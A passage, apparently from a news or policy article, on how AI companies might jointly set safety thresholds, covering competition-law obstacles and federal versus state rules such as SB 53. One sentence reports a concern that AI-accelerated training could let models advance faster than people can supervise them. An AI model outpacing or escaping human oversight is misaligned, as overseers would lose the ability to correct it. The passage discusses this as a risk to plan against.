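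AI research may be an easier place to start. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on how fast AI is progressing, which they say already fits the language of all three companies. It also fits one of Pachocki's main concerns, that AI could help discover better ways to train models as early as 2027, and that models could then advance faster than people's ability to supervise them. However, faster progress can be seen only once it has begun, which may leave little time to prepare.

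Competition law is another obstacle, because both the United States and the European Union restrict agreements between rivals to limit what they sell. A good purpose may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Such rules address a real danger, because AI developers that met to agree on a safety limit could also agree to keep it loose. The US government once accused carmakers of similar collusion to hold back cleaner technology.

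A government could avoid much of this problem by setting the limit itself. Exame reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has called for mandatory national safety rules based on what AI systems can do, along with a voluntary initiative among leading developers. National rules could be stronger than state laws, but they could also replace them, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode the states with a weaker law, companies could no longer face fines for breaking their frameworks or have to explain why they changed them.
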